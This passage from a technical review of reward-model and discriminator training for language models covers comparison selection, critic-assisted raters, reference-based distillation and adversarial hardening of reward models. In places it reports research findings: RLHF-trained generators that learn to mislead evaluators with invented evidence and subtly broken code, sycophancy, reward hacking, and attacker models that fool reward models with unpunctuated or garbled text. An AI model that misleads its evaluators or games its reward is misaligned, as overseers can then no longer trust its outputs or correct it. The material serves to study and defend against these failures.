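where n is the number of comparisons and a and b are constants. If both curves continue, a million comparisons with the information-directed schedule will match a billion offline, a saving of 1,000 times. The offline measurements stop at about 200,000, so the projection extends that curve 5,000-fold. On these rounded figures, every doubling of the comparisons in the new schedule would have to be worth about 4.5 times as many offline comparisons, and a small error in either value of b would change the answer enormously.

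A very large ratio is conceivable, though, because Aouad and colleagues' limit on what comparisons chosen in advance can achieve rises so slowly that even a modest further gain may need a vast number of them. No one has yet measured how good a generator a million well-chosen comparisons would produce, which is what matters to a developer.

### When disagreement is a poor guide

Choosing comparisons by disagreement has had mixed results. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues sampled many pairs of clips and showed people those on which their ensemble of reward predictors disagreed most. In some tasks, this led to worse performance than choosing pairs at random. They called the method a crude approximation and thought it would be better to estimate how useful each answer from the rater would be.

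Clarke (2019), in *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, used small simulated tasks to test seven possible explanations for why choosing pairs by uncertainty may not beat choosing them at random. When the task was to balance a pole on a moving cart, none of four ways of measuring uncertainty did significantly better than random choice. Selection by uncertainty did help when Clarke filled half the pool with copies of a single pair, because it avoided the copies on which random choice wasted comparisons. The task was probably too easy, since an agent could learn it from about 30 comparisons, too few for the ensemble to estimate its uncertainty reliably.

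Selecting comparisons by uncertainty helped on a grid of 16 squares with a goal in one square and deadly lava in another. An agent moving at random reached the goal in about 1 per cent of clips and the lava in about 4 per cent, so most randomly chosen comparisons were between clips in which it reached neither. Selecting by uncertainty picked out the rare clips in which it reached one of them, and needed clearly fewer comparisons. The result comes from only three runs.

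Choosing ten pairs at once worked less well than choosing one at a time. Ten pairs can each look informative but all give the discriminator the same information. According to Clarke, Christiano and colleagues chose as many as 500 pairs at once. Asghari and colleagues chose 64, but each came from a different prompt, which probably reduced the overlap.

Clarke concludes that selection should help when informative pairs are rare enough for random choice to miss, but common enough to appear among the candidates. The first condition may often not hold for language models, because almost any two answers to a varied set of prompts differ in some informative way, whereas two clips of an agent wandering across a grid may not.

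Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) give roughly that explanation for a negative result in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They trained language models of up to 7 billion parameters with an online version of DPO, using other models as judges. Their selection method chose the prompts on which the generator was least certain, then the pairs of responses with the widest gap in the scores implied by the generator's own probabilities. It had no consistent advantage over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long.

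The method did make one model, Gemma-2B, more stable. When it was trained for harmlessness on random pairs, some runs collapsed, which lowered its average accuracy on general benchmarks by about 10 or 12 points, depending on the judge. With selected pairs, its accuracy hardly changed. Oh and colleagues tested only this one selection method, which doesn't use an ensemble, so their result is weak evidence against Asghari and colleagues' approach.

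Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, come closer to a direct test. Thirty language models answered each prompt, an ensemble estimated the quality of the answers, and each selection method picked one pair per prompt for a judge model. The researchers then used the resulting comparisons to train a generator with DPO and, separately, a discriminator. The table gives the improvement over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over four benchmarks for the generator and measured on RewardBench 2 for the discriminator:

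| Pair chosen | Generator | Discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two answers likely to be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Training on the most uncertain comparisons produced a worse generator than training on random ones. The discriminator's results differed by less than 0.02, which Melikidze and colleagues treat as noise. Pairs with a large gap in quality were best for both the generator and the discriminator, and 5,000 to 10,000 of these comparisons trained a better generator than 60,000 random ones. Pairing two strong answers also did badly, so a good winning answer was not enough by itself.

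### Which pairs are informative

Other researchers recommend nearly the opposite. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favours near-ties, arguing that the most ambiguous pairs are the most informative. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) prefer pairs that differ moderately in reward and are drawn from a wide range of answers. They report better results than with other selection methods.

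Some of this disagreement comes from what the comparisons are for. Take a discriminator with a single weight w, which gives an answer the score w × h, where h is some feature of the answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information that one comparison provides about w is

P × (1 − P) × (h(a) − h(b))²

where P is the probability that people prefer *a*. P × (1 − P) is largest for a tie, which is the case for near-ties. But if the two answers tie because they are nearly identical, h(a) − h(b) is close to zero and so is the information. When w is 1, the product peaks at a score gap of 2.4, where people choose the better answer 92 per cent of the time. This supports Shen and colleagues' preference for moderate gaps.

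DPO trains on a comparison by making the winner more likely and the loser less likely. In a near-tie, the rater picks the slightly worse answer almost half the time, so almost half of these updates go in the wrong direction. When one answer is much better, the rater's choice is easy to predict, but far fewer updates go in the wrong direction. Melikidze and colleagues explain their results in essentially this way.

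Asghari and colleagues' algorithm selects pairs differently for the discriminator and the generator. The discriminator trains on the pairs for which its predictions are least certain, while most of the generator's pairs match a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one. This may be why selecting pairs by disagreement worked there but failed when the same comparisons had to train the generator directly, although neither experiment isolates this effect.

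### Answers that convince without being correct

When raters share a mistake, every member of an ensemble learns it, so selecting comparisons by disagreement between members doesn't pick out the affected cases. Asking raters about those cases anyway wouldn't help, because they would repeat the mistake.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training can make such mistakes more common. Their generators, with about 7 billion parameters, either answered questions about a long passage and argued for the answer, or wrote short programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program. For the questions, the researchers trained one reward model on ratings of similar arguments and another on general chatbot preferences. For the programs, they imitated a hurried reviewer by rewarding any program that passed the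 two simplest tests.

Training raised the share of outputs that evaluators approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how many were correct. The researchers also looked at tasks that the generator got wrong both before and after training, and measured how often evaluators approved the wrong output:

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
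| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained generators invented more persuasive evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test that the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained generator's programs and tested them slightly more, so they were not putting in less effort. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the generators became more accurate and misled people far less often.

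Extra raters would not have solved this. Suppose five people judge each wrong answer independently, and each approves it with the probability in the top row of the table. A majority would approve the wrong answer 33 per cent of the time before training and 77 per cent after. Once most raters are wrong, adding more of them makes a wrong majority more likely. Retraining the discriminator on their approvals would teach it to reward these answers.

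Evaluators with more time would presumably have caught more of the errors. But developers can't give every comparison unlimited time, and as generators take on harder tasks, even careful evaluators may not be able to check the outputs.

### Giving raters a critic

A critic model can point out faults that a rater would miss. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used RLHF to train a version of GPT-4 to criticise code. Contractors inserted bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and then rated critiques of the code, and the critic learned from those ratings. It caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors working alone, even though the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who worked with the critic wrote more thorough reviews than contractors alone and reported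 fewer nonexistent bugs than the critic alone.

McAleese and colleagues then ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Where the critic reported a problem, a second contractor who read the critique gave the answer a substantially lower rating in 24 per cent of cases. Without critiques, second contractors did so for only 6 per cent of flawless-rated answers. The comparison mixes two effects, because the critic's reports determined which answers were reviewed again and also showed reviewers what to look for. The researchers lacked the resources to train one generator with the critic's help and another without it, so they don't know whether better reviews lead to a better generator. They also warn that a critic may remove some human biases while adding consistent new ones.

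Later tests have found less benefit from simple forms of help. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told evaluators that a model was right most of the time but not always. The methods they tested had no overall advantage, although in one study, showing arguments for both answers did help when the model was wrong. They also reanalysed data from an experiment with more encouraging results and found that its success was probably due in part to evaluators knowing things the models didn't, an advantage that will shrink as models improve.

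*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) has people judge critiques, and then critiques of critiques, in the hope that each step is easier than the last. On one set of mathematics questions, a small model was right 46 per cent of the time. People who judged its answers using critiques were right 53 per cent of the time, and 56 per cent with another level of critique.

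Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, combined assistance with a method for choosing what people look at. The task was to fact-check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of verdicts that agreed. Alone, it was right 87.7 per cent of the time, compared with 80.6 per cent for a majority vote of human raters. When they gave people only the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, overall accuracy rose to 89.3 per cent. They chose the cut-off using the same sentences, so this figure may be slightly too high.

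The raters did better still when they saw the evidence the AI had found, without its reasoning or verdict. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3 per cent, which implies that people got about 85 per cent of the difficult sentences right, up from 71. Showing them the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence made them rely on it too much. As raters gained practice, however, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of assistance began to do harm.

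Sending people only the uncertain cases has the same weakness as selection by disagreement. By these figures, the AI misjudged about 125 of the 1,638 sentences on which it was confident, and raters could not correct these errors because they never saw those sentences.

A critic can create shared errors if every rater reads the same critique. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small trial of academic peer review in which four people who had read the same AI critique of a paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are weak evidence, and closer agreement might mean that the critique was right. But if it was wrong, ratings like these would give a discriminator training data with less of the disagreement that might have revealed the mistake.

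## Discriminators that compare outputs with reference answers

A developer who already has good answers, written by people or by a stronger model, can train a discriminator without having raters or critics judge every new pair of outputs. For each prompt, the reference answer is labeled the winner and the generator's output the loser, and the discriminator trains on the usual Bradley-Terry loss, as in a relativistic GAN. The generator then trains on the discriminator's scores for its outputs. One reference answer can be used throughout a training run, because each new output for the same prompt provides another comparison without more human labeling. But the label is no longer based on anyone's opinion of the output, which is marked as the loser even if people would have preferred it.

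### Christiano's guessing game

Christiano described a version of this in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. A human and a machine each choose an action for the same situation. An evaluator sees both actions and guesses which one the human chose, gaining a point for a right guess and losing one for a wrong guess. The machine gets the opposite score, so it learns to act as the human would. Nobody has to define success or rate anything.

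In Christiano's setup, the human has to do the task properly but otherwise tries to do it in a way the machine can copy, whereas the real examples in an ordinary GAN are fixed. His example is a video game in which human players sometimes collect a star and the machine can't learn to. The evaluator may learn that anyone who collects a star is human. The machine then keeps trying to collect stars and scores very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score in some other way. If the human notices this and stops collecting stars, the evaluator has to find another difference.

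The machine can learn a task this way only if the human and the machine can both do it in the same way. For example, a human who can only walk and a machine that can only crawl have no shared way of moving. Christiano also noted that the evaluator and the machine have to stay at roughly the same level, as experiments with GANs had shown.

Most systems built since then use reference answers that are fixed in advance, so the human cannot adapt them to the generator. Some instead train the generator to imitate the references before adversarial training starts, or hide unimportant differences from the discriminator.

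### Generative Adversarial Distillation

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, applied the idea to distillation from a teacher whose owner releases only its text. The usual method trains the generator to reproduce the teacher's answers token by token. The generator then practises continuing the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own, mistakes included. Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD) lets it learn from its own answers. The game is

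max over G, min over D: E[−log sigmoid(D(reference) − D(generated))]

where G is the generator and D(y) is the discriminator's score for answer y. Training has two stages:

1. **Warm-up.** For one pass through the data, the generator imitates the teacher's answers, while the discriminator learns to score those answers above the generator's.
2. **Adversarial training.** For two more passes, the generator writes eight answers to each prompt and GRPO updates it, with each answer's score as the reward. The discriminator then takes a Bradley-Terry step on eight pairs, each consisting of the teacher's answer and one of the generator's.

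The discriminator starts as a copy of the generator with a scalar head. The generator's reward is the discriminator's raw score, so the reward doesn't level off when the gap between the teacher's answer and the generator's is wide.

Chi and colleagues used 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and took GPT-5-Chat as the teacher. For the evaluation, GPT-4o wrote an answer of its own to each test prompt and then graded both answers out of 10. The reported score is the generator's share of the two grades, so 50 means parity. The teacher itself scored 51.7. The table shows what happened when Chi and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time:

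| Version | Generator | LMSYS-Chat | Three other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAD | 3B | 48.9 | 47.9 |
| Cross-entropy loss for the discriminator | 3B | 47.9 | 46.4 |
| 7B discriminator | 3B | 47.8 | 46.9 |
| Imitation only | 3B | 47.5 | 46.2 |
| GAD | 7B | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| No warm-up for the generator | 7B | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| No warm-up for the discriminator | 7B | 49.0 | 47.7 |
| 14B discriminator | 7B | 50.5 | 49.9 |
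| Imitation only | 7B | 49.2 | 48.3 |

These differences are small when converted to grades. If GPT-4o gives its own answer 8 out of 10, a score of 48.9 corresponds to a grade of about 7.7, and 47.9 to about 7.4. Still, the cross-entropy loss, which classifies each answer separately, removed most of GAD's advantage over imitation.

The warm-up results fit Christiano's point about parity. The discriminator could easily tell the generator's answers from the teacher's when the generator had no warm-up. A discriminator with no warm-up gave feedback that was too uninformative to improve the generator much. However, a generator that skips the warm-up also misses a whole pass of direct imitation, which may explain part of its lower score.

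In another test, Chi and colleagues trained a discriminator on the answers of a warmed-up generator and then froze it. After about 300 steps, the generator was exploiting it with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, about four times the teacher's average on the test prompts. GAD ran for thousands of steps without this happening, although the 7B generator's average answer on those prompts grew from 345 tokens to 414, compared with the teacher's 329. GPT-4o may have rewarded some of that extra length. Human raters also favoured GAD, which won more than half the time and lost less than 30 per cent of the time in almost all comparisons with the original model or the imitation-only one.

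### What the ideal score measures

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove what a perfect discriminator of this kind would learn. Take one prompt and two possible answers, a and b. The teacher gives answer y with probability τ(y), and the generator gives it with probability q(y). Answer a beats b whenever the teacher happens to give a and the generator gives b, which has probability τ(a) × q(b). Answer b beats a with probability τ(b) × q(a). The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the predicted odds match these frequencies:

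e^(r(a) − r(b)) = τ(a) × q(b) / (τ(b) × q(a))

Taking logarithms gives

r(a) − r(b) = log(τ(a) / q(a)) − log(τ(b) / q(b))

One formula satisfies this for every pair of answers at once:

r(y) = log(τ(y) / q(y)) + c

The constant c can differ between prompts but does not affect the generator, because GRPO subtracts each prompt's average score. The proof assumes that there are finitely many possible answers, that both models give each of them with nonzero probability, and that the discriminator can assign any score to any answer.

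The ideal score is therefore high for answers the teacher gives more often than the generator does, and low for answers the generator gives more often. A GAN's ideal discriminator measures the same ratio. If there are equal numbers of reference and generated answers, the cross-entropy loss has the same ideal scores, with c equal to zero. The one-point advantage of the Bradley-Terry loss in GAD must then come from how discriminators learn in practice.

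If the generator follows the policy gradient of this score in small steps, it reduces KL(generator, teacher), which barely penalises leaving out some of the teacher's answers. In a toy experiment by Chi and colleagues, a generator too simple to copy its teacher's whole distribution concentrated on the part it could reach, whereas training by imitation spread it over the whole distribution. The part it could reach resembles Christiano's shared ground between human and machine, except that here no human acts to enlarge it.

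### Keeping the generator's old answers

The ideal score depends on q, so it changes whenever the generator does. Suppose an earlier version of the generator often invented citations, but the current one does so in only 1 per cent of its answers, while the teacher does so in 2 per cent. The ideal score now favours invented citations because they are more common in the teacher's answers. A discriminator trained only on the generator's newest answers would also be trained on few examples of the old failure.

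Ma and colleagues therefore keep a pool of the latest 4,096 comparisons and draw half of each discriminator batch from it. Each comparison in the pool keeps its prompt, the teacher's answer and the generator's answer from that time. The generator still trains only on new answers. If 30 per cent of the pooled answers and 1 per cent of the new ones contain invented citations, the share in the mixed batch is 15.5 per cent, and the ideal score penalises them again.

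Ma and colleagues give an example with two kinds of answer. The teacher gives A 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent, and the current generator does the reverse. With only new answers, the ideal score gap between A and B is

log(0.8 / 0.2) − log(0.2 / 0.8) = 2.77

If the pooled answers are half A and half B, a mixed batch contains 35 per cent A and 65 per cent B, and the gap is

log(0.8 / 0.35) − log(0.2 / 0.65) = 2.01

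The discriminator still scores A higher, but its scores depend less on the generator's latest state. In this simple case the smaller gap would not affect the generator, because GRPO divides it out. The pool affects training only if it changes the order or relative spacing of three or more scores, as it would in practice.

Old answers also introduce a bias, since the ideal score no longer describes the current generator. Ma and colleagues prove that the pool makes the scores more accurate if it reduces their random error by more than it adds in squared bias. Their pool holds only about 16 updates' worth of comparisons, which should limit the bias. Christiano had suggested a longer memory, with the evaluator trained on all of the machine's strategies so far, weighted equally. He warned that if the evaluator responded only to the latest strategy, the two could keep cycling through the same strategies.

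GPT-5 Chat was again the teacher, and the generators were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Both methods used the same number of discriminator examples and updates. Averaged over four prompt sets, the pool scored 1.0 to 2.0 points higher than GAD, depending on the generator and on which of three language models was the judge. It scored higher in all 24 combinations of generator, judge and prompt set, but these combinations share prompts, so they are not independent tests.

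The discriminator also became steadier. In one run of 748 updates, its accuracy at telling the teacher's answers from the generator's newest ones was as follows:

| | GAD | With the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 0.894 | 0.903 |
| Standard deviation over the run | 0.087 | 0.068 |
| Lowest accuracy | 0.414 | 0.461 |
| Times below 0.5 | 6 | 1 |

### Learning from a discriminator that usually wins

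Here, a mean discriminator accuracy near 0.89 did not stop the generator from learning, and the slightly more accurate discriminator trained it better. In a GAN with the original loss, a discriminator that accurate would already give the generator a weak gradient. Accuracy depends on the gap between the teacher's answers and the generator's, but the policy gradient depends on the gaps among the generator's own answers, which can stay informative even if the discriminator ranks all of them below the teacher's.

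GAD's loss does not directly reward the discriminator for keeping those smaller gaps. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the teacher's score and the generator's average score stay fixed, the loss is lowest when all the generator's answers get the same score. For example, if the teacher's answer scores 3, two generated answers that both score 1 give an average loss of 0.13, while answers that score 0 and 2 give 0.18. The ideal discriminator would still score two generated answers differently if the teacher, relative to the generator, gave one more often than the other. But a long answer almost never occurs twice, so a real discriminator has to infer such differences from general features of the text.

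In a full GAD run, about 8.5 per cent of the groups had nearly flat scores, with a standard deviation less than 0.15 times the overall one, and this share hardly changed during the run. Cui and colleagues add a term to the discriminator's loss that pulls each group's scores towards the spacing of a normal distribution. Fewer than 2 per cent of groups were then flat, and all of these contained eight identical answers. Cui and colleagues report consistent gains over GAD, although the added term also spreads out the scores of answers that are equally good.

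Robot experiments show more clearly that a discriminator's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the generator will improve. In *TAD*, Zhu and Wang (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to put objects on a plate, using a fixed set of recordings from a better-trained model. The original generator succeeded 26.2 per cent of the time. An early discriminator reached an accuracy of almost 0.998 within a few steps, but the generator didn't improve. Weaker training lowered the accuracy to between 0.7 and 0.8, and success stayed at about 26 per cent, which suggests that saturation was not the cause.

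A later discriminator, which received only the positions of the arm's joints, did no better at first. Success rose to 68.8 per cent with the same discriminator recipe and a generator learning rate 25 times as high. More updates on each batch raised it to 76.6 per cent, compared with 81.6 per cent for a method in which the teacher scored every action. Zhu and Wang caution that these runs differed in other ways. Even so, lowering a discriminator's accuracy is evidently not enough to make it useful, and a generator that fails to improve may have the wrong training settings.

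Some researchers worry that as the generator's answers approach the references, a discriminator that reads one answer at a time will have to guess, making its scores mostly noise. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) reports unstable training for this reason. Its discriminator instead compares an expert's answer with the generator's and either picks the better one or declares a tie, an option that proved crucial.

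### Reference answers in place of a checker

Tasks with exact answers can test whether the discriminator learns what makes an answer good or only how it looks. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) trained generators on three such tasks without feedback on whether their answers were correct. The discriminator, a language model, read one answer at a time and estimated the probability that the answer was a reference. This probability was the only reward. The generator could reason before answering, but the discriminator saw only the final answer.

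To stop the discriminator from pulling too far ahead, Bou and colleagues skipped its updates whenever its recent accuracy rose above a threshold, with a limit on how many they could skip in a row. The table compares the results with direct imitation of the references and with reinforcement learning that used an exact checker:

| Task | Imitation | Exact checker | Smaller discriminator | Larger discriminator |
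|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 0.5% | 93.8% | 86.1% (0.6B) | 94.9% (4B) |
| Writing code that combines given numbers to reach a target | 44.9% | 85.8% | 71.8% (1.7B) | 87.8% (32B) |
| Working out a molecule's formula from a text description of its structure | 94.5% | 67.9% | 77.3% (8B) | 81.6% (32B) |

With a large enough discriminator, reference answers were at least as useful as the checker. On the chemistry task, this may be because a checker gives no signal when all the answers in a group are wrong, whereas a discriminator can still score some of them higher than others. But imitation did best on that task. The comparison also somewhat favours the discriminators, because Bou and colleagues trained the generators for longer when using a discriminator.

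In the multiplication task, the discriminator's accuracy fell towards 0.5 as the generator improved, but it still tended to give higher scores to answers with smaller errors. Near-chance accuracy therefore didn't make it useless, as *Escaping the Verifier* might suggest.

Larger discriminators helped here but not in GAD. The rule for skipping updates may explain this, since it lets a developer use a more capable discriminator without it picking out the reference answer every time. The difference in tasks may also matter, because recognising a chatbot's style takes little ability, while spotting a wrong product of two four-digit numbers requires some knowledge of multiplication.

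Bou and colleagues also asked generators to write abstracts of research papers. The references were all biomedical, but the prompt didn't mention this. With a discriminator that kept learning, nearly all the generated abstracts became biomedical and remained varied. They also tried a frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was shown a real abstract next to each generated one and was told that the real ones were biomedical. Over-optimisation still occurred with this judge. Its rewards rose steadily, but 125 of the final 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters and were not biomedical.

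### Earlier attempts and image generators

The same approach had given weaker results with small language models. In *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Generative Reward Modelling* (2023), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained discriminators to tell expert answers from generated ones. Their question-answering generators stopped learning when the discriminator judged almost everything fake. In a later test with 1.4-billion-parameter models, people graded answers to 30 prompts as good, average or bad. The best result was a net gain of five grades across the 30 prompts, which is too small to be strong evidence of improvement.

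For images, *Fake it till You Make it* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) used 500 attractive pictures in place of a million human choices. A discriminator learned to tell these pictures from a generator's output. The generator then made ten images for each prompt, and DPO trained it to prefer the highest-scoring one to the lowest. The researchers repeated this three times, retraining the discriminator on the generator's latest images. The FID, for which lower is better, fell from 72.1 to 66.2, then 65.0, then 63.6.

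Fourteen volunteers preferred the trained generator's images to the original's 74.4 per cent of the time. They didn't compare the trained generator's images with those from a generator trained on the million human choices. Three automatic predictors of human preference were used for that comparison. With the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, the new method scored slightly higher on two of them and equal on the third. With the newer SDXL, the generator trained on human choices scored higher on all three.

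The discriminator of Liu and colleagues receives an image but not its prompt, so it cannot penalise a harmless image that doesn't match the prompt. When they used safe images as references, the rate of inappropriate output from Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 42 to 18 per cent, but a standard measure of how well images matched their prompts also fell, from 0.70 to 0.59.

Another image method, Adv-GRPO, uses the score from a real-or-generated discriminator directly as the reward in GRPO. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that people preferred Adv-GRPO's images to those of two baselines more than 70 per cent of the time.

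### Resemblance and quality

All these discriminators measure how much an output resembles the references, and people may like it for other reasons. The formula for the ideal score makes the problem easy to see. Suppose the generator gives excellent answers more often than the reference source does, and poor ones too:

| Kind of answer | Reference source | Generator | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|
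| Excellent | 5% | 20% | −1.39 |
| Ordinary | 90% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Poor | 5% | 20% | −1.39 |

Excellent and poor answers get the same score, and training makes both less common, although human raters would rank the excellent answers highest. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the discriminator shouldn't learn to tell good generated answers from real ones. To address this, they trained the discriminator less than the generator, which weakens the right signal as well as the wrong one.

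Comparing outputs with reference answers does little harm when few answers are acceptable. The product of two numbers, for example, has one correct value, so an output that matches the reference is right. But an explanation can be good in many ways, and the discriminator may prefer explanations that resemble the references even when others are just as good.

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested this with human-written bug fixes and stories. A generator rewarded only for resembling human bug fixes learned to make small edits, as people do, but didn't fix more bugs. Damani and colleagues point out that an edit's size is visible in the examples, while its correctness is only implicit. On stories, the same kind of reward kept the generator's style close to that of human writers but barely raised how often a judge model preferred its stories to a human's.

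A discriminator can also rely on superficial features. When Damani and colleagues gave theirs whole stories, it relied heavily on length, and the generator's stories swung between long and short. They fixed this by having another model summarise each story's plot, style and tone, and giving the discriminator only the summary. This requires the developer to decide in advance which differences matter, which is part of what human raters would otherwise have decided.

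Performance in mathematics also suffers when the discriminator reads the working. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter generator with GAD and tested it on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Its accuracy rose only from 24.2 to 27.5 per cent. Having the teacher score each answer instead raised it to 61.6 per cent, and checking answers against criteria based on a comparison of the teacher's and generator's answers raised it to 65.0 per cent. GAD's discriminator reads the full solution and can reward writing style, while the discriminator of Bou and colleagues sees only the result. This may explain why the two methods performed so differently, although Hong and colleagues were testing GAD as a rival to their own method.

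They also tested directly whether answers that resemble the teacher's are correct, by computing the probability that a teacher model assigned to each of a fixed set of solutions to the AIME problems. A correct solution was more probable than an incorrect one only 35 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. Scores based on the criteria ranked the correct solution higher 90 per cent of the time. This shows that resemblance to a teacher can be a poor guide to correctness, but it isn't a test of GAD's discriminator, because the teacher's probability is only one of the two terms in the density ratio.

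One experiment by Bou and colleagues shows the same problem in another form. Their generator wrote abstracts for research grants from the titles alone. People who had or were working towards a biomedical PhD then saw each generated abstract beside the real one and tried to identify the fake. They chose wrongly 55 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the generator before training and 21 to 37 per cent for leading commercial models. With a margin of error of 9 points, the 55 per cent error rate is no better than guessing.

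The evaluators weren't asked which abstract was better, though. Like real abstracts, the generated ones described preliminary findings and planned follow-up experiments, but the generator had no findings to describe. An abstract that honestly left them out would have been easier to recognise as generated, so the discriminator would have rewarded it less. A rater who knew the findings were invented would presumably have chosen the honest abstract.

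### When human comparisons are still needed

Reference answers are enough when a developer has plenty of them and would be satisfied with a generator that matches them, as when distilling a chatbot into a smaller one or copying a house style. The developer needs no human ratings during training, and updating the discriminator as the generator improves takes only computation.

Training still requires human comparisons when the generator should do better than the references, because once it matches them, the ideal discriminator gives every answer the same score and the generator can learn nothing more from it. Human comparisons are also needed when no references exist, as with the backflip a simulated robot learned in 2017.

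The two sources of feedback can also work together. Damani and colleagues multiply them:

reward = V × D

where V is 1 if an output passes a test and 0 if it fails, and D is the discriminator's probability that it came from a human. For stories, the test was whether a judge model preferred the generated story to a human's. Training on this reward raised the win rate against human stories, according to a different judge, from 2 to 22 per cent. Training on the judge's preference alone did slightly better but made more than half the stories ominous in tone, compared with 10 per cent of the human ones. The preference supplied a sense of quality that the discriminator lacked, and the discriminator kept the generator from winning with a single kind of story. A reward model trained on human comparisons could take the judge's place, though Damani and colleagues did not try this.

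The reference answers can also improve. Christiano pointed out that the human in his game could use AI assistants, so imitation need not be limited to what people can do unaided. But someone still has to compare the assisted answer with the old one to decide whether it is better.

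## Training the discriminator on outputs that fool it

Developers usually discover a discriminator's worst mistakes when the generator exploits them. They can also look for these mistakes in advance through adversarial training. They search for outputs that score highly but shouldn't, label them as the losing outputs in comparisons, and retrain the discriminator.

An output that fools the discriminator is unusually good training data. Suppose the discriminator scores a nonsensical answer 3 and a sensible one 1. If the labeler prefers the sensible answer, the Bradley-Terry gradient on each score has magnitude 0.88. If the discriminator had ranked the pair correctly by the same margin, the magnitude would be 0.12.

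Labelling the outputs is the hard part, because a high score doesn't show whether an output deserves it. The label can come from a new human rating, an automatic check or an assumption.

Human ratings work for almost any task. In the oversight loop, the generator already finds exploits, and raters make the discriminator harder to fool by marking them down. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) traces a more deliberate version to a 2016 proposal by Amodei and colleagues to search for outputs on which a reward model and human annotators disagree. Amodei and colleagues did not build it, and Bukharin and colleagues expect it would be expensive and difficult.

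An automatic check, such as comparing a result with a known answer, takes little effort but works only on tasks with checkable answers. An assumption, such as that corrupting a good answer makes it worse, applies to more tasks but is sometimes false. For example, deleting a random sentence from a rambling answer may improve it.

### Assuming that a strange answer is a bad one

Bukharin and colleagues trained a separate language model, the attacker, to fool a reward model r₁. A second reward model, r₂, served as a rough check on quality. The attacker's reward was

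r₁ − λ × r₂, if r₁ is above the average for ordinary answers to the prompt

r₁ − C, otherwise

The constant C is large enough that the reward is always lower in the second case. The weight λ is usually greater than 1, which steers the attacker towards answers with low r₂ scores. Suppose λ is 2. An answer that scores 5 on r₁ and 1 on r₂ gets a reward of 3, while an answer that scores 1 on r₁ and −2 on r₂ gets a reward of 5, even though the two models' scores are further apart on the first answer.

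The researchers kept the attacks on which the two models disagreed far more than usual. They paired each attack with an ordinary answer that scored above average and assumed the ordinary answer was better. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attacker no longer succeeded.

The attacker fooled three leading reward models, one of them with 340 billion parameters, in more than 80 per cent of attempts. These models gave high scores to answers with no punctuation or with random text in the middle. After reward models were trained on such outputs, generators could train against them for three times as many steps before over-optimisation set in.

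The labelling assumption seems safest in extreme cases. In a simulated test, disagreement between two reward models was almost uncorrelated with the quality of ordinary answers (−0.05) but strongly negatively correlated with the quality of the attacker's answers (−0.70).

The method can also miss exploits that fool both reward models, and models trained on the same data are likely to share such weaknesses. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested the method on sycophancy, where a model gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees. Ordinary RLHF raised the rate of sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B from 34.1 to 67.6 per cent. The rate was 47.6 per cent with a reward model hardened by Bukharin and colleagues' method, and 43.1 per cent with one retrained on exploits from Beigi and colleagues' own attacker.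 The best result, 36.4 per cent, came from leaving the reward model frozen and using another network to detect likely exploits and reduce their reward.

*HARVE* (2026) avoids retraining too. It edits the weights w that a scalar reward model applies to its final internal state h. A small set of matched good and exploitative answers reveals directions in h that go with exploits, and the method removes the part of w that lies along them. For a single direction u of length 1, the new weights are

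w − (w · u) × u

Moving h along u then has no effect on the score. Across eight reward models, this edit outperformed fine-tuning and preserved general accuracy, but it would also remove any useful information about quality that lay along u.

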